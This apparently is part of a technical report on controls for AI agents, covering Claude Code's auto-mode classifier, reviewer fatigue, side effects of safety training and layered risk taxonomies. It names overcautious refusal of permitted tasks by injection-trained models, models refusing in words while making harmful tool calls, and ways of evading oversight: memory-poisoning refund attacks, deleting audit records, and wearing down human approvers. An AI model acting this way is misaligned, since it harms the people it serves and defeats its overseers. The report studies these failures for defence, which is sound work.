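| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding these testers as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. (The 137, 110, 116 and 910 are calculated by subtraction from the published figures.)

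Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits fatigue, though testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fatigue within the session cannot be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start. Turan's simulation, in which the reviewer begins with a perfect record, therefore looks far too optimistic.

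The experiment's numbers probably don't hold for developers at work. Testers may have been less careful because none of their own projects or data were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a classifier might do worse on ambiguous ones. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

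Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

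### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the default in interactive sessions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules that would allow almost any code to run.
2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, apart from sensitive files such as its own settings.
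3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue, much like the guardrail feedback described earlier.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second reasons about the same input and makes the final decision.

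The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into approval and keeps hostile text in web pages from reaching it, but it also removes evidence. In the shop, such a classifier would receive a call to refund $640 but not the order record showing that the kettle cost $64.

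Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 8 or 9 of every 100 harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduces the chance of even one wrongful block in 100 harmless actions to about 33%, if errors are independent. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

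In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Tests by other people

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. Agents sometimes used such edits to achieve the same effect when the command-line tool they expected was missing. Of the 160 actions that did reach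 it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to their harder tasks, and don't think the two results conflict. Their test concentrates on cases where the user's consent is doubtful, which is the weakness Anthropic itself had found. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Most file edits inside the project still skip the classifier.

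A command's text may also not be enough to judge whether it is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that clears out old build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, reports what changed to a separate model, and undoes the command if that model rejects the changes. In tests with harm hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode, though with another company's model as the classifier. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The method suits code better than refunds, because the shop cannot take back a payment or an email by restoring a copy.

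Two outside firms also tested auto mode with Anthropic's involvement. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, whose miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against recent Claude models even with the permission checks off, so this test could show almost nothing about how much protection auto mode adds.

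### Taking over from the classifier

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

This gives the person fewer decisions, but some of them come when the person lacks the context to judge them. Suppose the shop adopts the same design and the supervisor stops following individual tickets. She then gets a request to refund $90 to a new card. The agent has already tried a gift card and two larger payments on the same ticket, and the classifier blocked all three. The $90 looks reasonable on its own. To judge it, she needs the earlier attempts, the reasons for the blocks and the order record, but she has 30 seconds to decide. Approving the refund also returns the rest of the ticket to the classifier.

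The person asked to approve an action may be away. Claude Code asks the user before it deletes certain critical folders, such as the home directory, but in auto mode the terminal prompt expires after two minutes and the deletion does not run. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops asking and refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This is safe when the user is away, but it may leave the work unfinished.

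Anthropic has changed what happens after repeated blocks in runs with no user to ask. In March, it described ending the run as protection against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now carries on without the blocked action. This avoids abandoning a long task over a few false alarms, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find a route that the classifier allows.

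The classifier can also lose the user's instructions. It treats "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block, but it rereads the conversation for each check, so it can miss the instruction if compaction has removed it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

None of these tests measured how well people decide when auto mode returns control to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer notices them, and checking whether the reviewer disagrees with the agent less over time. The shop could plant a fraudulent claim in the supervisor's queue each week, with the payment switched off. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may well be right, but it assumes that people who rarely review anything will review these changes carefully.

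### Fewer prompts, better prompts or no prompts

A sandbox avoids many approval requests by limiting what an action can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which isolates shell commands from the network and most of the computer's files and allows writing only in the folder where the user started the agent. These limits apply even when nobody is watching. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can by default retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox if the retry is approved, so a tired reviewer can still let a command past the limits. A strict setting turns these retries off. Someone also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability and make exceptions for work that needs the network. Even within the sandbox, the agent can delete the files it is allowed to change. A sandbox works well with a classifier, and Anthropic's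 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

Another option is to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, but the 39% rejection rate isn't a detection rate, since people also reject plans because they want different work. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the person who approves it may never see the command that goes wrong. In Claude Code, one way to approve a plan also switches the session to auto mode, which leaves approval of the individual steps to the classifier.

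Showing people fewer approval prompts may not be enough to improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

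| Who decides | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model sent people all seven excess actions and only three harmless ones for approval, and they still approved nearly half of the excess actions. Boredom probably doesn't explain this. Many of the actions looked helpful, and 84% of the people in this group let the assistant phone the airport although nobody had asked it to. People who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left them to decide later. The study used one short simulation with no real money at stake, and its three designs differed in several ways at once,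 so it cannot show why the rule-writers approved more.

Yan's results suggest that a prompt should state what the user originally asked for and what the agent wants to do. The shop could also replace the supervisor's 200 requests with a daily list of totals for each customer and order, so she would notice a large claim split into small refunds.

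## Can training a model against one risk make it worse on another?

The supervisor would have less to review if the model proposed fewer bad refunds in the first place. Vendors try to achieve this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output. Redaction keeps a card number away from the model, whereas these methods change how the model responds to whatever it receives. Four kinds are common:

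- Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and adjusts its weights to make the better answer more likely.
- Unlearning adjusts the weights so that the model stops producing chosen knowledge or behaviour, such as instructions for making a weapon.
- Model editing finds the parts of the model most responsible for a behaviour, such as repeating a stereotype, and changes only those.
- Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single training example has much influence on the result.

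Suppose the shop's vendor uses one of these to make its model disclose less personal data. The vendor will probably test whether it does, but may not test whether the model has also become more willing to help with fraud.

### Nine risks before and after a defence

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for such side effects with a method called CrossRiskEval. It describes a model *M* by nine risk scores,

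R(*M*) = (*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*₉),

and compares the scores before and after a defence. A higher score always means more risk.

| Category | Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Toxic language in the model's answers |
| Safety | Misuse | Failing to refuse harmful instructions |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless questions |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to tell stereotypes from other statements |
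| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotypes |
| Fairness | Bias query | Failing to refuse questions built on stereotypes |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy differently from most people |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Failing to refuse direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Giving real email addresses in response to extraction prompts |

The study covered 32 defended models. Meng and colleagues trained 18 of them by applying each of six defences to three small models, and took the other 14 from the defences' developers. For each model, they examined the six measures outside the category that the defence targeted. They excluded 26 comparisons from the totals because the risk started near zero and barely changed, leaving 166.

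They ran each model five times before and after the defence, with matching random seeds, and calculated

relative change = (average after − average before) / average before × 100%,

with a small minimum for the denominator so that it is never zero. A paired t-test then estimated whether random variation between runs could explain the difference. They classified each result as:

- a conflict if the risk rose and *p* < 0.05;
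- a synergy if the risk fell and *p* < 0.05;
- inconclusive otherwise.

| Models | Conflict | Synergy | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained for the study | 42 | 37 | 18 | 97 |
| 14 published by developers | 41 | 8 | 20 | 69 |
| All | 83 | 45 | 38 | 166 |

The defence significantly changed another risk in 77.1% of comparisons, raising it in half of all comparisons and lowering it in about a quarter. Some of the increases were small. In one, the model agreed with 42.4% of stereotypes, up from 41.5%. The t-test accounts only for variation in a given model's answers, so a vendor who repeated the same training might get a different result.

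Other changes were large enough to matter. NPO, an unlearning method that Meng and colleagues used to protect privacy, raised the share of harmful instructions that Llama-3.2-1B did not refuse from 37.1% to 50.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered that share from 46.8% to 40.9%. RMU, another privacy method, lowered the share on the smaller model to 34.0%. A vendor therefore can't infer the side effect from the name of the method or from a test on another model.

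A second case comes from DAMA, a model-editing method for reducing stereotypes. The version of Llama 2 13B that DAMA's developers published failed to refuse 64.9% of harmful instructions, up from 40.0%, and 43.6% of direct requests for private information, up from 25.0%.

### Why a weak test can miss the change

One of the published models was Mistral 7B trained with Safe Unlearning, a defence against harmful answers. The model refused every direct request for private information before and after this training. Meng and colleagues then tried extraction prompts, which are phrases for the model to complete, such as "the email address of [name] is". It gave the correct address 33.8% of the time before the training and 54.1% after.

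A direct request tests whether the model refuses. An extraction prompt is less likely to trigger a refusal, so it better tests what the model can still produce. Some of the extraction prompts also included real names and addresses as examples, so the model may sometimes have guessed a correct answer from the pattern rather than recalled it.

With Safe Unlearning on Llama-3.2-1B, the share of direct requests the model did not refuse fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, but leakage rose from 20.0% to 22.6%. A vendor who tested only direct requests would have reported better privacy. The leakage test may be more relevant to the shop, because an agent often fills in an address as part of a tool call without anyone asking it to reveal one.

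### How much of the change comes from the defence?

Any further training can change a model, so Meng and colleagues gave the original models ordinary training on school maths problems in four of the conflict cases. They roughly matched the learning rate, batch size and number of steps used for the defence.

| Model and defence | Affected risk | Change after the defence | Change after maths training |
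|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Based on the comparison, ordinary training of similar size is unlikely to explain the whole increase in these four cases. It may explain part of it, because maths training also raised the risk in two cases. Other harmless training data might have a different effect. A general loss of ability is also an unlikely explanation, since none of the 18 models trained for the study lost more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

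In seven cases, Meng and colleagues also examined the models' neurons, small units whose activations, or levels of activity, affect the output. In each case, they found between 30 and 185 neurons that pushed the targeted risk and the other risk in opposite directions. They then ran the defended model with these neurons' activations set back to their values in the original model.

In the NPO case on Llama-3.2-1B, the probability that the model would begin its answer to a harmful instruction with a word of agreement had risen from 23.8% to 30.9%. Resetting 83 neurons lowered it to 24.1%. In the five cases where the other risk had risen, resetting reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase, while resetting similar neurons chosen at random reversed at most 3.5% of it.

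This is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the side effect. It does not establish that they are the main cause, because resetting them reversed less than half of the increase in three of the five cases. Another limitation is that the experiment measured the probability of a single word, which is only a rough guide to the full answer.

### Freezing the neurons during training

Conflict-Aware Freezing applies this finding before the damage occurs. It fixes the weights attached to the conflicting neurons and trains the rest of the model as before, until the defence meets its original target. The developers measure the result as

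offset = (risk with original defence − risk with freezing) / (risk with original defence − risk before defence) × 100%.

| Model and defence | Affected risk | Before defence | Original defence | With freezing | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3211 | 0.4358 | 0.3957 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.3712 | 0.5020 | 0.4191 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.2970 | 0.3551 | 0.3095 | 78.5% |
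| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3185 | 0.3771 | 0.2621 | 196.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.5900 | 0.5990 | 0.5900 | 100.0% |

An offset of 100% returns the risk to its level before the defence, and anything higher takes it below that level. In the Gemma case, the defence raised the score by 0.0586, and freezing lowered it by 0.1150, almost twice as much. Percentages can make small effects look large, as in the last row, where the 100% offset removed an increase of only 0.009.

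The method needs access to the weights, so the shop would need its vendor to apply it. The vendor would also have to know which second risk to keep from getting worse, because the neurons to freeze depend on the pair of risks. Meng and colleagues report results after freezing for the affected risk and general ability, but not for the other risks. Freezing might therefore make a third risk worse without their results showing it.

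### What happens when the model has tools

CrossRiskEval shows that a defence can change the model layer in unintended ways. Its models answered prompts and did not use tools, so the study does not show how often an agent would fail as a result. Studies of agents provide some evidence on this, but their results are mixed.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) used 97 ordinary agent tasks to test models trained to resist prompt injection. The training methods were StruQ, which teaches a model to treat marked-off text as data instead of instructions; SecAlign, which uses preference training to make it ignore injected instructions; and Meta SecAlign, a later version from Meta. The tasks contained no real attacks, but Li and Zhao added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results.

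| Model | Injection training | Valid first action (%) | Finished before the step limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

Outside text cannot have caused the failures on the first action, because the agent had not yet received any. Models trained with StruQ mostly produced malformed tool calls, while those trained with SecAlign refused. When one task called for a quarterly report in a folder, a SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for doing so. The framework kept prompting it to try again, and it refused each time until it ran out of steps.

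Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training systematically destroys an agent's competence, but their own results don't support so broad a claim. Meta SecAlign finished almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama 3, although the base models differ slightly. When Li and Zhao marked tool results as untrusted input, as Meta intended, it finished 89.7% of tasks. Llama 3 with StruQ also recovered from most of its bad first steps. The unfinished tasks in the last column are exactly those that reached the step limit, so an agent that finished with a wrong answer would apparently count as a success.

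Li and Zhao also report that Llama 3 refused 82.7% of attacks before SecAlign training and 26.7% after it. However, they had selected 160 of the 289 attacks in the test set because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, so the drop does not show that the training made the model less secure overall.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have similar side effects. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of the examples included a tool call. The researchers then asked the models to fetch a web page, either for a harmful purpose or to summarise it.

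The training cut harmful calls by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%. Two others stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and the last produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model had only one training run, and all the runs used the same settings, so better settings might have avoided some of these failures.

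An agent can refuse in writing and still make the harmful tool call. Before this training, 33.6% of the models' harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The shop's agent could likewise tell a customer that it can't pay her claim and call the refund tool in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues tested only a tool that reads web pages, so the rate for payments may differ.

Newer models show a similar gap between words and actions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave six models dangerous requests as text and then as tasks for a physical robot. They refused 72% of the text requests but only 18% of the 612 robot trials. GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of the text requests but none of its robot trials. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that, in most of the models tested, giving the model tools weakened an internal signal associated with refusal. Restoring the signal stopped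 only a minority of unsafe tool calls in most models, usually by making the agent call no tool at all.

These failures are not inevitable. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several methods that train agents on safety and useful work together. One combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of harmless tasks that need several tool calls. The training that Nawal and colleagues used had no examples of such tasks. Another method, FATE, turns an agent's own failures into training examples and selects them for usefulness as well as security. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that FATE reduced successful attacks and increased completed tasks in all five categories of an agent benchmark. In banking, the attack success rate fell from 87.5% to 59.4%, while the task completion rate rose from 9.4% to 34.4%. Most of these attacks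 still succeeded, and the agent had completed very few tasks to begin with.

Teaching a model to check for danger before it acts may help it both refuse harmful tasks and do better on harmless ones. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B with and without explicit safety checks. The version with checks refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 59% without them. It also scored higher on harmless tasks, at 0.61 compared with 0.42.

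*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that part of the apparent trade-off comes from scoring agents only on whether they refuse or comply. For an agent, the safe choice is usually to do the task without exceeding its authority. In the kettle case, that means refunding $64 to the original card. A test that counts refusals would rate a model that wrongly refuses the refund as safer than one that pays the correct $64, and would give a model that wrongly pays $640 the same score as the correct one.

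## How do layered risk taxonomies divide an agent system?

Teams that want to find side effects like these before customers do often start from a risk taxonomy, a set of categories for the ways a system can go wrong. Reviewers use the categories as a checklist, and researchers use them to count which risks have had attention. A taxonomy can sort risks by the component involved, the attacker's technique, the cause, the agent's behaviour or the harm.

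Suppose hidden text in a receipt gets a shop's agent to pay a refund it should have refused. Reviewers could classify the failure by component (tools, because the receipt arrived through one), attack (prompt injection), cause (the model treated a customer's document as an instruction), behaviour (an unapproved payment) or harm (financial). All five are correct. If a list mixes these kinds of category, two reviewers may file the same incident differently, and someone adding up the categories may count it twice.

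Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Agent DoG* (2026) criticises earlier taxonomies for this kind of mixing. They often list prompt injection, which is a source of risk, next to unauthorised access, which may result from it. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The paper's introduction classes unauthorised access as a harm, while a later passage classes it as agent behaviour.

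Sorting by attack can also make it harder to see where a control should go. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, compares two real cases and files both under "insecure plugin design", a category in an older list of language-model application risks from the security foundation OWASP. In the first, a malicious add-on secretly copied outgoing email to an attacker. In the second, text in a project's files could make GitHub's coding assistant run an attacker's commands. The first calls for checking add-ons before installing them, while the second calls for treating file contents as untrusted and limiting what the assistant can run. Chu chose the OWASP labels, so the cases illustrate the problem more than they independently test it.

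### Seven layers and four time classes

Chu's alternative is the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), which sorts attacks by the part of the system they target:

1. **Foundation** is the trained model. Attacks on it include hidden behaviour planted during training.
2. **Cognitive** covers the reasoning and plans that the model produces during a task.
3. **Memory** covers stored notes and searchable documents.
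4. **Tool execution** covers tool calls and their results.
5. **Coordination** covers messages between agents.
6. **Ecosystem** covers the models, software packages and tool servers that developers install.
7. **Governance** covers logs, monitoring and accountability.

Each layer has a trust boundary, meaning something it accepts without checking. The memory layer, for instance, treats retrieved notes as reliable, and the governance layer treats logs as an accurate record of what the agent meant to do. The foundation and cognitive layers share model weights, but Chu separates them because an attacker can either change the weights or feed false premises into the reasoning, and these attacks need different defences.

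LASM also has four time classes, based on the delay between planting an attack and the resulting harm. In T1 the harm comes within the same model call. In T2 it comes later in the same session, and in T3 in a later session, through something written to memory. T4 has no session limit and includes slow drift in an agent's behaviour and backdoors in the weights that stay inactive until triggered.

Chu illustrates T3 with an invented help-desk agent that handles refunds. A customer attaches a PDF with microscopic text telling the agent to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent stores the instruction and answers the ticket normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Each session's log looks routine, so finding the attack requires comparing sessions.

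The kitchenware shop's 30-day limit on notes would have stopped this attack, but it also deletes the supervisor's note about the faulty mixer. LASM has a category for the attack but not for the lost note, because no attacker caused the loss.

Guardrails and human approval are separate layers in the shop but not in LASM. Chu lists them as defences that belong to other layers, so asking a person to confirm an action is a control on tool execution. This classification helps in deciding where to put a defence but is less useful for recording what happens when the supervisor gets 200 requests a day. Chu does note that the quality of human review falls as volume rises.

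### What the survey counted

Chu used LASM to map research on agent security. A search for work from January 2021 to April 2026 returned 1,634 records, of which 116 papers met the criteria. The map has 28 cells, one for each combination of seven layers and four time classes. Chu assigned each paper to one or more cells, making 144 assignments.

Of these, 105 were in T1 or T2. The foundation and tool layers together had 59. The six cells that combine the top three layers with T3 or T4 had only 9 (6.3%), whereas an even spread would have given them about 31. Chu says this zone contains the most severe threats but gives no severity scores, so the claim that research effort doesn't match severity rests on judgement.

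One person did all the coding, and nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed. Chu tested the result by recoding eight doubtful papers and by randomly dropping papers and changing cells, and the share in the sparse zone stayed below 9%. These tests cover random mistakes but not systematic bias. The coding rules introduced such a bias by assigning ambiguous papers to the lower layer and the faster time class, which moved them away from the sparse zone. On the other hand, Chu included 26 recent preprints because they addressed sparsely covered areas. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

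Chu also found no published defence for seven of the 28 cells and says that three of the seven contain documented attacks. Three seems too low, because by the survey's own counts six of the seven contain papers. One of them, the foundation layer at T4, includes published work on backdoors that survive safety training.

Chu's survey has no cell for papers showing that a defence at one layer caused a failure at another. Chu might code such a paper under the defence, the layer that failed, or both, but the counts would not show that one caused the other. The survey therefore can't be used to measure how much research exists on such failures.

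### A theorem about controls at different layers

Chu also offers a mathematical argument for putting a control at every layer. Let *X*ᵢ be the data that a control at layer *i* can observe. The theorem uses two definitions:

- A control at layer *i* is *pure* if *X*ᵢ alone determines whether it raises an alert.
- An attack is *localised* at layer *j* if its payload appears only there and the data at every other layer has the same probability distribution as it would without the attack.

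For any two different layers *i* and *j*, the theorem states that

P(control at *i* alerts | attack at *j*) = P(control at *i* alerts | no attack).

The alert depends only on *X*ᵢ, and the attack doesn't change the distribution of *X*ᵢ, so it doesn't change the probability of an alert.

Nearly all of this follows from the definition of "localised". If an attack on one layer changes nothing observable at another, a control that checks only the other layer cannot detect it. It is still unclear how many real attacks meet the definition.

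Chu's main text uses a looser version, which requires only that the attacker introduce the payload at a single layer. Chu then argues that the other layers see no change because each handles a different kind of data. That doesn't follow, because the planted note in the help-desk case sits in memory but leads to a $2,000 refund call at the tool layer six weeks later. The formal version in the appendix avoids the problem by making "no change at other layers" part of the definition.

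The stricter definition excludes most attacks that would worry the shop. If the distribution of tool calls stays the same, the agent is not paying more refunds or paying them to different people. An attack on memory that costs the shop money through the refund tool will usually change those calls, so it doesn't count as localised in memory. The tool's $100 limit would have rejected the $2,000 payment without any information about the planted note. Chu acknowledges that dangerous attacks often span several layers, and states in the appendix that the theorem does not cover attacks whose payload does so.

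Chu also argues that most deployed defences are pure. That may be true of simple filters, but 5 of the survey's 15 classes of defence, including human review and input and output filtering, protect two layers each. Protecting two layers isn't quite the same as reading data from both, but it suggests that many real controls don't fit neatly into one layer.

The theorem does support the modest design rule that a control cannot react to data it never receives. For example, a check on the customer's message can't find hidden text in a receipt that the agent opens later. The shop should therefore establish what data each check receives. Chu goes further and concludes that every layer without a defence is exploitable in the worst case and that defences at all seven layers are necessary. The theorem does not show that all seven are needed against attacks that leave traces at several layers.

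It also leaves out what the added controls might do to one another. The theorem compares a control's alerts with and without an attack. To measure a side effect, the shop would have to compare

P(harm | control on) with P(harm | control off),

and the theorem contains neither quantity. In the redaction failure, there was no hidden payload to detect. The appendix also excludes effects that pass through the agent, such as safety training that changes how the model reasons. Many of the side effects measured in experiments with agents take exactly that route.

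Chu's recommended defences could have such effects too. The recipe for preventing memory poisoning includes a system that stores a note only when several sources agree on it. According to the survey, this system stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%. In the shop, it might also reject the supervisor's instruction about the mixer, because she is the only source. The recipe lists the attacks that could still get through, but not the legitimate notes the agent might lose.

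### Following a failure across layers

MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, by contrast, assumes that the most valuable findings come from how layers interact. MAESTRO is a method for threat modelling, or working out in advance how a system might be attacked or fail. Its seven layers are roughly the model, data operations, the agent framework, infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and services.

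Reviewers examine each layer separately, then carry out a required cross-layer analysis using a checklist and seven patterns. In one pattern, poisoned data leads an agent to make a bad decision, which then reaches other agents. In another, a user with limited rights works through an agent whose own account has more rights. An outside system trusts the agent's account, so the user can do things the rules don't allow.

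In a worked example, an agent approves expense claims. Company policy requires receipts above $25, but the model makes up a rule that expenses under $1,000 need none. The agent stores this rule in its working memory, and a later search returns it as if it were company policy. When an employee claims $950 without a receipt, the agent approves the payment.

Separate reviews would probably miss the full sequence. Someone reviewing the model might list invented facts as a general risk without asking where they go next. A data reviewer might protect the database from outsiders but overlook the model as a source of false records. A framework reviewer would find that the agent had called the right tool correctly. Under MAESTRO, reviewers trace the data from layer to layer. The example was invented to illustrate this point, so it doesn't show how often reviewers who use the method find real failures.

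Two of the patterns resemble failures in the shop. In one, a compromised agent deletes audit records so that its actions stay within normal thresholds and pass the security controls. The shop's redaction has much the same result without an attacker. In the other, an agent produces so much work that human reviewers start approving it unread. MAESTRO attributes the volume to the agent, but in the shop it came from the fraud team's decision to send doubtful cases to the supervisor. Someone using the pattern might therefore recognise the supervisor's fatigue without tracing it to the fraud team's control.

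Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, divide an AI system into 11 layers and focus on reliability rather than security. From the bottom up, the layers are hardware, power, system software, AI frameworks, models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning and agentic AI. A failure does not have to involve an attacker, so the taxonomy includes ordinary faults such as the broken courier feed.

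Failures can move up or down the stack. A memory error in a processor can corrupt the model's weights and cause wrong answers, while poor reasoning by an agent can overload the infrastructure below it. The shop's agent might do this by repeatedly retrying refunds while the fraud check is down.

This stack divides computers into more detail than agents. Four of its layers lie below the model, while planning, reasoning and coordination between agents all share the top one. It also treats monitoring as a layer that can fail, either by missing problems or through alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings. In one example, a driver update crashes a railway's monitoring system and delays maintenance. The update was meant to maintain one part of the system but disabled a safeguard in another, much as the redaction did.

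### Sorting by source, behaviour and harm

*Agent DoG* labels each failure by source, failure mode, and kind of harm instead of dividing the system into components. It lists eight sources of risk, such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool result; eleven failure modes, such as flawed planning or acting without confirmation; and ten kinds of harm. The receipt attack would be an indirect prompt injection that led to an unconfirmed action and caused financial harm. Because source and harm have separate labels, a failure no longer has to be classified as either prompt injection or financial loss.

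The harms include "functional and opportunity harm", which covers an agent that fails to do its job. This taxonomy could record a wrongly blocked refund there as one result of an overcautious control, but it has no source category for the control itself. AgentDoG-1.5, a guardrail from the same project, wrongly blocked the auditor's list. The nearest source category for that error would be "unreliable or misinformation", which leaves out the guardrail that caused it.

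Microsoft's taxonomy is based on failure modes. Its AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published the first version in April 2025. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of testing deployed agents:

- supply-chain compromise;
- goal hijacking, which redirects the agent without fully taking it over;
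- false claims of authority between agents;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen;
- contamination of a session's context;
- abuse of plugins and the protocol that connects tools;
- disclosure of the agent's internal design.

These categories classify risks by different criteria. Goal hijacking describes what an attacker achieves, visual attacks describe a technique, and plugin abuse describes where the attack happens. A poisoned tool description from an outside registry could count as both supply-chain compromise and plugin abuse. This overlap would distort a count of incidents, though it may matter little to testers, who want a broad set of things to try.

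Microsoft reports that bypassing human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently. They wore reviewers down with requests, used approval steps that didn't always trigger, and combined actions too small to warrant review into harmful results. Microsoft says this happened at "very high frequency" but gives no numbers.

Its recommendations include breaking a combined action into parts before asking for approval, and basing the prompt on the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description. This would give the supervisor more of the information she needs. But breaking actions into parts could also mean more prompts and add to the fatigue that attackers exploit. Microsoft suggests monitoring how often people receive requests and asking for more approval when an action is harder to reverse, which might limit the problem.

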